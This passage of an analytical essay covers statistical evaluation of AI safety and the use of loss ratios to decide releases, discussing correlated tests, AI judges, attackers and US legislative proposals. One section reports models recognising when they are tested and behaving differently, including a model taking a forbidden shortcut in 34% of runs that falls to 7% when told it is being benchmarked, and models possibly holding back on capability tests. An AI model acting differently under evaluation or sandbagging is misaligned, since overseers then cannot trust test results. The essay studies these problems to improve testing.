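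| Correlation between tests | Tests needed if a model must pass all of them | Share of good models released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Here the correlation is between the underlying scores of models in the same class (good or bad). Similar tests tend to miss the same flaws, so the developer needs many more tests to catch them. Each added test also increases the chance of rejecting a good model.

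If the tests are independent, requiring 15 passes out of 20 meets the 99% target and releases practically every good model. At a correlation of 0.3, even requiring all 20 passes misses the target, because only 86% of released models are good.

These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, not measured on real gates. They still show how much can depend on the correlation, which developers rarely measure. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team puts 500 candidates through 12 tests and releases those that pass all 12. If the correlation is 0.2, as the team assumes, it will release 0.4 bad models on average. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the team will release an average of 4.3 bad models.

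A team could skip the correlation model and estimate the gate's error rates directly, but in one case this would take about 221,000 models already known to be bad. Adding tests for different kinds of flaws is probably more practical.

### Passing once and passing every time

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it normally picks its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts on different runs.

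For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single run disagreed with the majority verdict of the 20 runs on about 7.5% of requests. The figure was 1.3% at temperature zero and 9.7% at the highest temperature, each compared with the majority of five runs at that temperature. One random run per request still gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate if the testers use the same settings as the product, but it is a poor way to find out which requests the model reliably refuses.

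Stronger models are also less consistent than their headline scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, the average fell to 86%.

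If each of those 16 answers had an independent 97% chance of being right, about 61% of families would pass. The real figure is higher because the errors are concentrated on particular questions. Most users would see fewer errors than the average suggests, and a few would see the same error repeatedly.

Different companies' models also share some weaknesses. On one question about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models made errors, although they did much better on the other three questions in the same family. Using a second company's model as a backup may therefore add less protection than multiplying the two failure rates suggests.

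### Failures that testers miss

An AI judge often decides which answers count as failures. Larsen had two judges label the same 35,005 responses. One labeled 5.6% of them as fully complying with the harmful request and the other labeled 8.3%, a failure rate about 50% higher. In a separate check, one judge gave different verdicts on identical responses for 9 of 154 requests.

Asking the same judge again doesn't help much, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one judge were worth between 1.1 and 1.8 independent ratings on one benchmark. For the judge whose ratings were most correlated, another ten added almost nothing. Testers would probably learn more by having people check a random sample of the answers the judge passed, to estimate how many failures it misses.

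### New users and new versions

A system's overall failure rate depends on which inputs it receives. If inputs of type $i$ make up a share $t_i$ of the total and fail with probability $q_i$, the overall rate is

$$\sum_i t_i q_i.$$

In a hypothetical example, a model fails on 1 in 10,000 ordinary requests and 1 in 20 requests in a rare language. If the rare language makes up 1% of the test, the overall failure rate is about 1 in 1,700. If it makes up 10% of requests in deployment, the rate is about 1 in 200, although the model hasn't changed.

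*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* compared two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By a standard measure of text similarity, the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. This shows only that the test prompts don't represent ordinary use. They may still resemble real attacks, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

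The system itself may also change. IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only if the system and its conditions of use are identical. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, suggest that this may be too strict. In their method, evidence about an old version supports a new one to the extent that the assessor has reason to believe the new version is no worse. The assessor might have such a reason if engineers fixed known faults and changed nothing else, or added an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe shutdown. Some doubt remains in both cases, since repairs sometimes introduce new faults.

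The same method works when a system moves to a new place. In one example, a company tests driverless cars in one city and wants to use them in another. It needs 95% confidence that the cars cause fewer than one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and it starts 90% confident that they are at least 100 times safer than that. Without evidence from the first city, the cars would need to drive 75.5 million miles in the second without a fatal accident.

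Suppose the cars have already covered 460 million such miles in the first city. The formula then requires about 17 million more miles if the assessor is 95% sure that the second city is no more dangerous, and none if the assessor is 99% sure. The result therefore depends heavily on the assessor's confidence, which has to be justified with evidence from outside the driving record.

A new filter that can only block an AI model's answers is similar to the added monitor. It can't create new harmful answers, though it may block harmless ones. But retraining can change the model's response to any input, so a developer would need much better evidence that the new version is no worse.

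### Attackers choose their inputs

An attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail and keeps using the ones that work. If someone publishes a successful attack, an input that was one in a billion during testing can become common within days. Testers then have no fixed mix of inputs to sample, so the failure rate under attack has no single value. Kaur points out that a measured harm rate depends on the attack method and the scoring rule as well as the model.

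A failure rate can still have a clear meaning if the rule describes the attacker. For example, the rule could require that a skilled team with two weeks and ordinary customer access succeed less than 10% of the time. Each trial is then a complete attempt by one team, and showing with 95% confidence that the requirement is met would take 29 independent attempts, all of them unsuccessful. The result would apply only to similar teams using the methods known at the time.

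Random variation in a model's answers makes attacks easier. Larsen looked at requests that a model had complied with at least once in 20 runs. The median expected number of tries before it complied was two, so a request that the model refused in a single-run test may succeed on the next try.

### Models that recognise tests

Some models released in 2026 show signs of recognising when they are being tested. Anthropic found that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal states linked a belief that it was being tested to a choice it made, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 (quoted in cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much this belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports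 that Chinese models had almost none of this awareness until early 2026 but were close to American levels by June.

Test results can understate how safely a model behaves in deployment, though people fear the opposite. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed the results a lot, and correct and wrong descriptions had opposite effects.

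*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that added one line to a task, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, and they come from a single task. If they hold up, a tester who found that the line hardly mattered for Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

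Testers can't correct for this effect with a fixed adjustment because it can go either way. If a model behaved perfectly whenever it recognised a test, and recognised 90% of them, 2,995 clean trials would support a bound of only about 1 in 100. If it recognised every test, the trials would give no evidence about its behaviour in use. This is close to Salako and Zhao's case of perfectly correlated tests, where a longer test doesn't help.

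Tests of dangerous capabilities have a related weakness. Completing a difficult task shows that a model can do it, barring a false positive, but a model that fails may have refused, lacked the right tools or deliberately held back. The result is a lower bound on the model's ability. Testers can measure how often their method reveals an ability by trying it on a model known to have it. But Kaur warns that this check will overstate the method's power if the new model recognises the test and the reference model doesn't.

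### How far the remedies go

A developer that needs a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 could build in a safety margin by testing for a rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes 29,956 trials without a failure. That tenfold margin is enough if the only error is that some types of input are up to ten times as common in use as in the test, or that the judge misses up to 90% of failures. The errors multiply when they occur together, so the margin is used up if difficult inputs are five times as common in use and the judge misses half the failures. No margin is large enough for a model that recognises every test, because it could behave well only during tests.

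Testers can also make the test harder than real use. If they raise the share of input types on which the system fails most, without changing the inputs within each type, the failure rate in the test should be at least as high as in use. Salako and colleagues note that this works only if the testers have correctly identified the difficult types.

Human intuition may be a poor guide to which types of input are difficult for AI models. Kelly and colleagues found that people did worst on mathematical and logical questions and best on visual ones, while models did the reverse. Testers should therefore choose difficult inputs from records of past AI failures, as Kelly and colleagues did. But a high failure rate on such a test doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use, because the test's developers chose questions that models get wrong.

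Monitoring after release avoids several of these problems because it covers the real system and the real mix of inputs. If reviewers check 300 random conversations a day, they have a 95% chance each day of seeing at least one failure when the failure rate is 1 in 100. To have the same chance when the rate is 1 in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 a day. They also have to recognise the failures, and by then some users may have been harmed. Monitoring is much better suited to frequent, minor failures than to rare catastrophes.

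The easiest remedy is to publish the assumptions next to the number. Kaur proposes a reporting template that includes what counts as one trial, how many answers the testers drew per prompt and how strongly the results are correlated. Readers of the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 can't work out how often a user would get a harmful answer. The card reports harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts, but the testers drew five answers per prompt and the card doesn't give the total number of harmful answers. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both exact counts, and no information about correlation.

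## How the costs of error should decide the target

Suppose a developer publishes every assumption behind its tests, and everyone who reads them agrees that there is a 5% chance the model is dangerous. These readers could still disagree about whether to release it. The developer might release a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and whether 5% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be.

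### From costs to a confidence level

Let $q$ be the assessors' credence that the model is dangerous, $C_R$ the cost of releasing a dangerous model and $C_D$ the cost of needlessly delaying a safe one. Releasing has an expected cost of $q\,C_R$, and delaying has an expected cost of $(1-q)\,C_D$. Release is justified when the first is no higher than the second, which rearranges to

$$\frac{q}{1-q} \le \frac{C_D}{C_R} = \frac{1}{L}.$$

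The left-hand side is the odds of danger, and $L$ is the loss ratio, which is the loss from a dangerous release divided by the loss from a needless delay. If a dangerous release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the odds of danger can be no higher than 1 to 100, or a credence of about 1%. Kaur uses this rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* to work out how much evidence a test has to supply.

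By the same rule, anyone who insists on a fixed credence in safety before release is acting as though $L$ had a particular value.

| Credence in safety required before release | Implied loss ratio |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A company that requires 95% out of habit therefore treats a dangerous release as 19 times as bad as a needless delay. That is probably too cautious for software that reads invoices, and far too lax for a model that might help someone start a pandemic. The rule also gives the largest acceptable doubt, $\varepsilon = 1/(1+L)$, which AI developers' "rule out" standards leave unspecified.

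In Kaur's example, a regulator sets $L$ at 100 and starts with even odds that the model is dangerous or acceptable, where an acceptable model gives harmful answers half as often as a dangerous one. The middle row below shows how many independent prompts the model must handle without giving a harmful answer. The other rows use the same formula.

| Loss ratio | Dangerous harm rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
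|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |
| 1,000 | 1,372 | 13,806 | 138,145 |

Raising $L$ from 100 to 1,000 requires only 50% more trials, while testing for a harm rate ten times lower requires ten times as many. People who disagree about whether a catastrophe is 100 or 1,000 times worse than a delay may therefore be fairly close on how much testing to require. The starting odds affect the number of trials in the same way. A regulator who starts by assuming a 10% chance of danger instead of 50% needs 478 clean prompts instead of 915. The rule gives no useful answer if someone treats a catastrophe as infinitely worse than a delay, because no finite test could then justify releasing anything.

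A classical confidence level implies a loss ratio only if the assessor also specifies a starting credence and describes an acceptable model. It takes 299 clean prompts to reach 95% confidence in a 1% bound. If the assessor starts from even odds and uses Kaur's half-as-harmful alternative, those prompts justify release only if $L$ is 4.5 or less. If the assessor instead starts with a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, they justify release for $L$ up to about 41.

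A loss ratio $L$ of 100 is hard to reconcile with an acceptable model that is half as harmful as the dangerous one. Suppose the dangerous model would do $200 million of harm, the acceptable one would do $100 million, and either would bring $101 million of benefits. Releasing the dangerous model would then lose $99 million, and needlessly delaying the acceptable one would forgo $1 million, so $L$ is 99. If harm is proportional to the harm rate, a loss ratio near 100 means that even the acceptable model is barely worth releasing.

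A regulator who thinks a dangerous release is 100 times worse probably has a much safer alternative in mind. If that alternative is a model that never gives harmful answers, the three counts for $L$ = 100 fall to 459, 4,603 and 46,050. The middle count matches the one for the reactor software at 99% confidence, because the two rules have the same formula under these assumptions.

### Who pays for each mistake

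When a release is delayed, the developer loses sales and customers wait a few months longer for any benefits of the new model. If a dangerous model is released, much of the harm falls on people who never chose to use it, such as the patients of a hospital that hackers shut down.

In an invented example, a needless delay costs $100 million, of which the developer loses $80 million and its customers lose $20 million. A dangerous release costs $10 billion, of which the developer would bear only $500 million in damages and lost business. For society as a whole $L$ is 100, so the chance of danger has to be below about 1%. For the developer $L$ is 6.25, so even with honest tests and correct arithmetic, the developer would find release worthwhile at any chance of danger up to about 14%.

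One remedy is to make the developer pay for more of the harm. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a discussion draft in the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act, that would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would bring the two loss ratios closer together. But a company can't pay more than it owns or has insured, so liability works least well for the largest harms.

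The other remedy is to have a regulator choose the standard. On this argument, the regulator should fix both the bound and the consumer's risk (the chance that a system too dangerous to accept passes the test), because together they determine the danger to the public. The producer's risk (the chance that a good system fails) mostly hurts the developer, which can reduce it by paying for a longer test.

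In the earlier example with a 1% bound, choosing the 531-trial plan over the 230-trial one cut the producer's risk from 21% to 1.7%. At Bhardwaj's $5 to $15 per run, the extra 301 trials cost at most about $4,500. They are worth buying for any developer that would lose more than about $24,000 from a wrongful rejection.

Under this division of labour, developers will tend to buy too little testing, because customers also lose from a delay but don't choose the length of the test. A small company may be unable to afford the longer plan. Regulators could set $L$ too high, because people blame them for a disaster they allowed but seldom notice a benefit that arrived a year late. Publishing $L$ before any results come in would at least let people argue about it. In the standard risk management process that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the criteria for acceptable risk are likewise set at the planning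 stage.

A letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of advocacy groups, posted by ARI (2026), also calls for the government to set binding safety standards. Its main argument is that AI companies have broken the public's trust. The argument from the costs of error is less accusatory and probably stronger, because it also applies to trustworthy companies.

### When delay also costs lives

The case for demanding high confidence is weaker when people die during the delay. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths in any of the futures they modelled, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

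Their result concerns the bound, which is how safe the cars have to be. How sure a regulator should be that the cars meet the bound depends instead on $L$. In an invented country, human drivers kill 35,000 people a year and driverless cars could take over a tenth of the driving. Delaying the cars for a year would cause 350 extra deaths if they are 10% safer than human drivers, and allowing them for a year would cause the same number if they are 10% more dangerous. The two losses are equal, so $L$ is 1, and the regulator should allow the cars as soon as they are more likely than not to be safer. Requiring 95% confidence would lead to more deaths on average.

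However, if the bad version of the cars were three times as deadly as human drivers, a year on the road would cause 7,000 extra deaths. $L$ would be 20, and a 95% requirement would be about right. If officials noticed the deaths and withdrew the cars within two weeks, there would be about 270 extra deaths, and $L$ would again be below 1. So the case for early release depends heavily on how bad the cars could be and how quickly officials could withdraw them.

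The strictest rule, requiring the RAND test's 275 million death-free miles before launch, would have kept nearly all of Waymo's driving up to June 2026 out of commercial service. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars had about 840 fewer injury crashes over that distance than human drivers would have. But nobody could have been sure of this in advance, and the rule would also have kept a less safe company's cars out of service.

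Delaying a language model usually does less harm, because people can keep using the previous one. In a three-month delay, they lose three months of the new model's improvements over the old one. People could still die as a result, for example if the new model is much better at finding treatments or fixing security flaws in hospitals.

### The burden of proof in Congress

Two American proposals from late 2026 put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the verification. A lack of evidence would therefore count against the developer. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

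Anthropic has circulated a draft bill with the opposite default, under which a model would stay available unless a federal court was persuaded to block it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the conditions for blocking a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to make the case to the court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

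Neither proposal was law on 4 December 2026. The MONITOR Act was one day old, and Anthropic's text was a discussion draft that the company had promised to revise in part.

The condition in Anthropic's draft, as reported, covers the size and timing of the harm but not its probability. If a court blocked a model only when a disaster was more likely than not, it would in effect set $L$ at 1. If it held that a 1% chance of a disaster was an imminent risk, it would set $L$ close to 100. The word "imminent" causes a separate problem, because an attacker might need months to turn a model's advice into a weapon. Requiring approval before release doesn't guarantee strictness either, since a regulator that approved every model with less than a 50% chance of being dangerous would also be setting $L$ at 1.

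Anthropic's draft would also require the court to consider how much a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. In terms of the loss ratio, the court has to weigh $C_D$ but not $C_R$. The $1 billion condition partly makes up for this, since it requires a large potential harm, but a risk of $1 trillion would count the same as a risk of $1 billion.

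Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended giving courts a meaningful standard on the grounds that the power to halt a model can be abused. Cimino accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" and compared the power to emergency orders on workplace safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that some AI mistakes are irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it later. Mowshowitz adds that even in workplace safety, officials can get a temporary restraining order without giving notice.

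The loss ratio supports something in between, because the cost of a block grows with its length. Suppose that blocking a safe model costs $10 million a day and releasing a dangerous one costs $10 billion. For a ten-day block, $L$ is 100, so a 1% chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify the block. For a year-long block, $L$ is about 2.7, and that chance has to be at least 27%. A law could therefore allow a short block on weak evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. The short block is only useful if someone spends those ten days testing the model or improving its safeguards, because otherwise the risk will be the same when the block ends.

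The proposals also differ on who would set the consumer's risk. Under Anthropic's draft, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for those evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audits. An evaluator could do this discreetly by choosing a short test that lets more bad models through.

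The July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license evaluators (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government standards, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The strictest proposal is the Ban Superintelligence Act. Wilkins reports that a company would need a permit even to work on "advanced" AI, a term that a new government department would define (*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, 2026).

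### Frequent errors that people can undo

An invoice reader and a model that can explain how to make a virus need different standards. For the invoice reader, the customer can calculate the highest acceptable error rate from its own costs. In a hypothetical case where the software saves 20 cents per invoice and each error costs $10 to fix, it pays for itself if it fails on fewer than 2% of invoices.

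In a trial on 300 invoices, the software makes three errors. The observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% upper limit is about 2.6%, so a rule requiring 95% confidence that the true rate is below 2% would reject the software. With a uniform prior, the chance that the true rate is above 2% is only about 15%. That is low enough to justify accepting the software even if the loss from wrongly accepting it is nearly 6 times the loss from wrongly rejecting it. The real ratio is probably close to 1, because a customer who wrongly accepts the software can switch it off the following week.

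A maximum failure rate with modest confidence is therefore enough here, and the customer and the vendor can write both into a contract. They need a few hundred realistic trials first and spot checks afterwards. This arrangement works badly for errors that hurt someone outside the contract. If most of the software's errors are on invoices in a rare language, the average failure rate may look fine to the customer while a few suppliers go unpaid. A separate limit for each affected group would help, but a regulator might have to require it.

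### Serious failures that testers can count

Software that calculates drug doses for nurses can kill a patient with a wrong answer, but testers can check thousands of its answers against the right ones. Acceptance sampling is best suited to cases like this. The regulator should fix the bound and the consumer's risk, and the developer can choose a longer test if it wants to allow for a few failures.

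The loss ratio can also set the consumer's risk. If the regulator starts from even odds and expects good software to make almost no serious errors, the consumer's risk should be about $1/L$, or 1% when $L$ is 100. Meeting a bound of 1 in 1,000 at that risk takes 4,603 trials without a failure. Kaur's stricter comparison takes 9,204, which would cost $46,000 to $138,000 at $5 to $15 per trial. Most companies that sell medical software could afford that. An expected pfd adds little here, because thousands of trials without a failure already rule out the very unreliable versions that would dominate the average.

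Software that passes the test may still perform differently in the hospital. Nurses may ask about unusual patients more often than the testers did, and the next update may change the answers, so the regulator also has to specify the mix of patients and decide when an update needs a new test. A fixed 1% consumer's risk would also be wrong for software that replaces a much more error-prone manual process, because delaying it would then lead to deaths and $L$ would be lower.

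### Catastrophes too rare to test for

If the bound is one failure in a million uses, Kaur's rule with $L$ = 100 requires about 9.2 million clean trials, which would cost at least $46 million at the same prices. Few developers could pay that for every version, so a confidence target for the whole system would usually go unmet. A limit on expected harm makes more sense here, because the estimate of harm reflects both the assessors' doubts about their own argument and the protection from backup safeguards. It needs a second limit on the chance that many copies fail at once, because an average can hide that risk.

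Splitting the system into safeguards makes testing easier, but by less than it seems. Suppose an AI system controls part of a power grid and a separate monitor can disconnect it. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, they fail together once in a million. To check this, testers have to measure how often the monitor misses the AI's real failures. Showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 such failures, and the AI would need about three million ordinary trials to produce that many. In practice, testers would create artificial failures and then have to argue that these resemble the real ones.

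A blackout affects everyone on the grid, so a legislature or a regulator should set the limits. The regulator also has to approve the starting credences, which are the weakest part of the method. Two honest assessors might put the chance of a fault shared by the AI and its monitor at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and no practical test would show which was right. The regulator could always use the higher figure, but then the most pessimistic assessor could block a deployment alone.

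### Dangerous capabilities

A model that can help someone make a biological weapon may do irreversible harm, especially if anyone can download it. The loss ratio is therefore high, which favours the precautionary default of applying safeguards unless the danger is ruled out.

How much doubt is acceptable depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards costs $10 billion. If effective safeguards would cost users $20 million when the model is safe, $L$ is 500, and the developer should apply them when the chance of danger is above 0.2%. If the only effective precaution is to hold the model back, at a cost of $1 billion, $L$ is 10 and the limit is about 9%. A developer who sees a 3% chance of danger should therefore apply the safeguards, but wouldn't have to hold the model back if no effective safeguards existed.

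The best evidence for such a decision comes from skilled attackers, and a few attempts may be enough. In Kaur's illustration, each failed campaign divides the odds of danger by nine, so if the odds start even, three failures are enough for $L$ = 100 or $L$ = 500. If the attackers would succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time instead of 10%, each failure divides the odds by only 1.5, and reaching $L$ = 100 takes 12 failures. Each campaign has to start from scratch with a different team.

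The government should set the acceptable doubt, because the public bears most of the harm. Outside evaluators should run at least some of the campaigns, since a developer that runs them all can choose weak attackers. The strongest objection is that, as models improve, testers may never again be able to rule the danger out, so a temporary precaution could become permanent. This would hurt defenders who need the same abilities to find security flaws. The loss ratio partly reflects this, because $C_D$ grows as the restriction does more harm. It may then make sense to give vetted users access while keeping the limits for everyone else.

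Competition also weakens the case for holding back. If a rival will release an equally dangerous model next month, a developer that waits prevents only about a month of harm, so $C_R$ is much smaller than it looks. Anthropic makes a similar argument for not committing to pause alone. The argument is weaker for a national regulator, which can stop both companies unless one is abroad.
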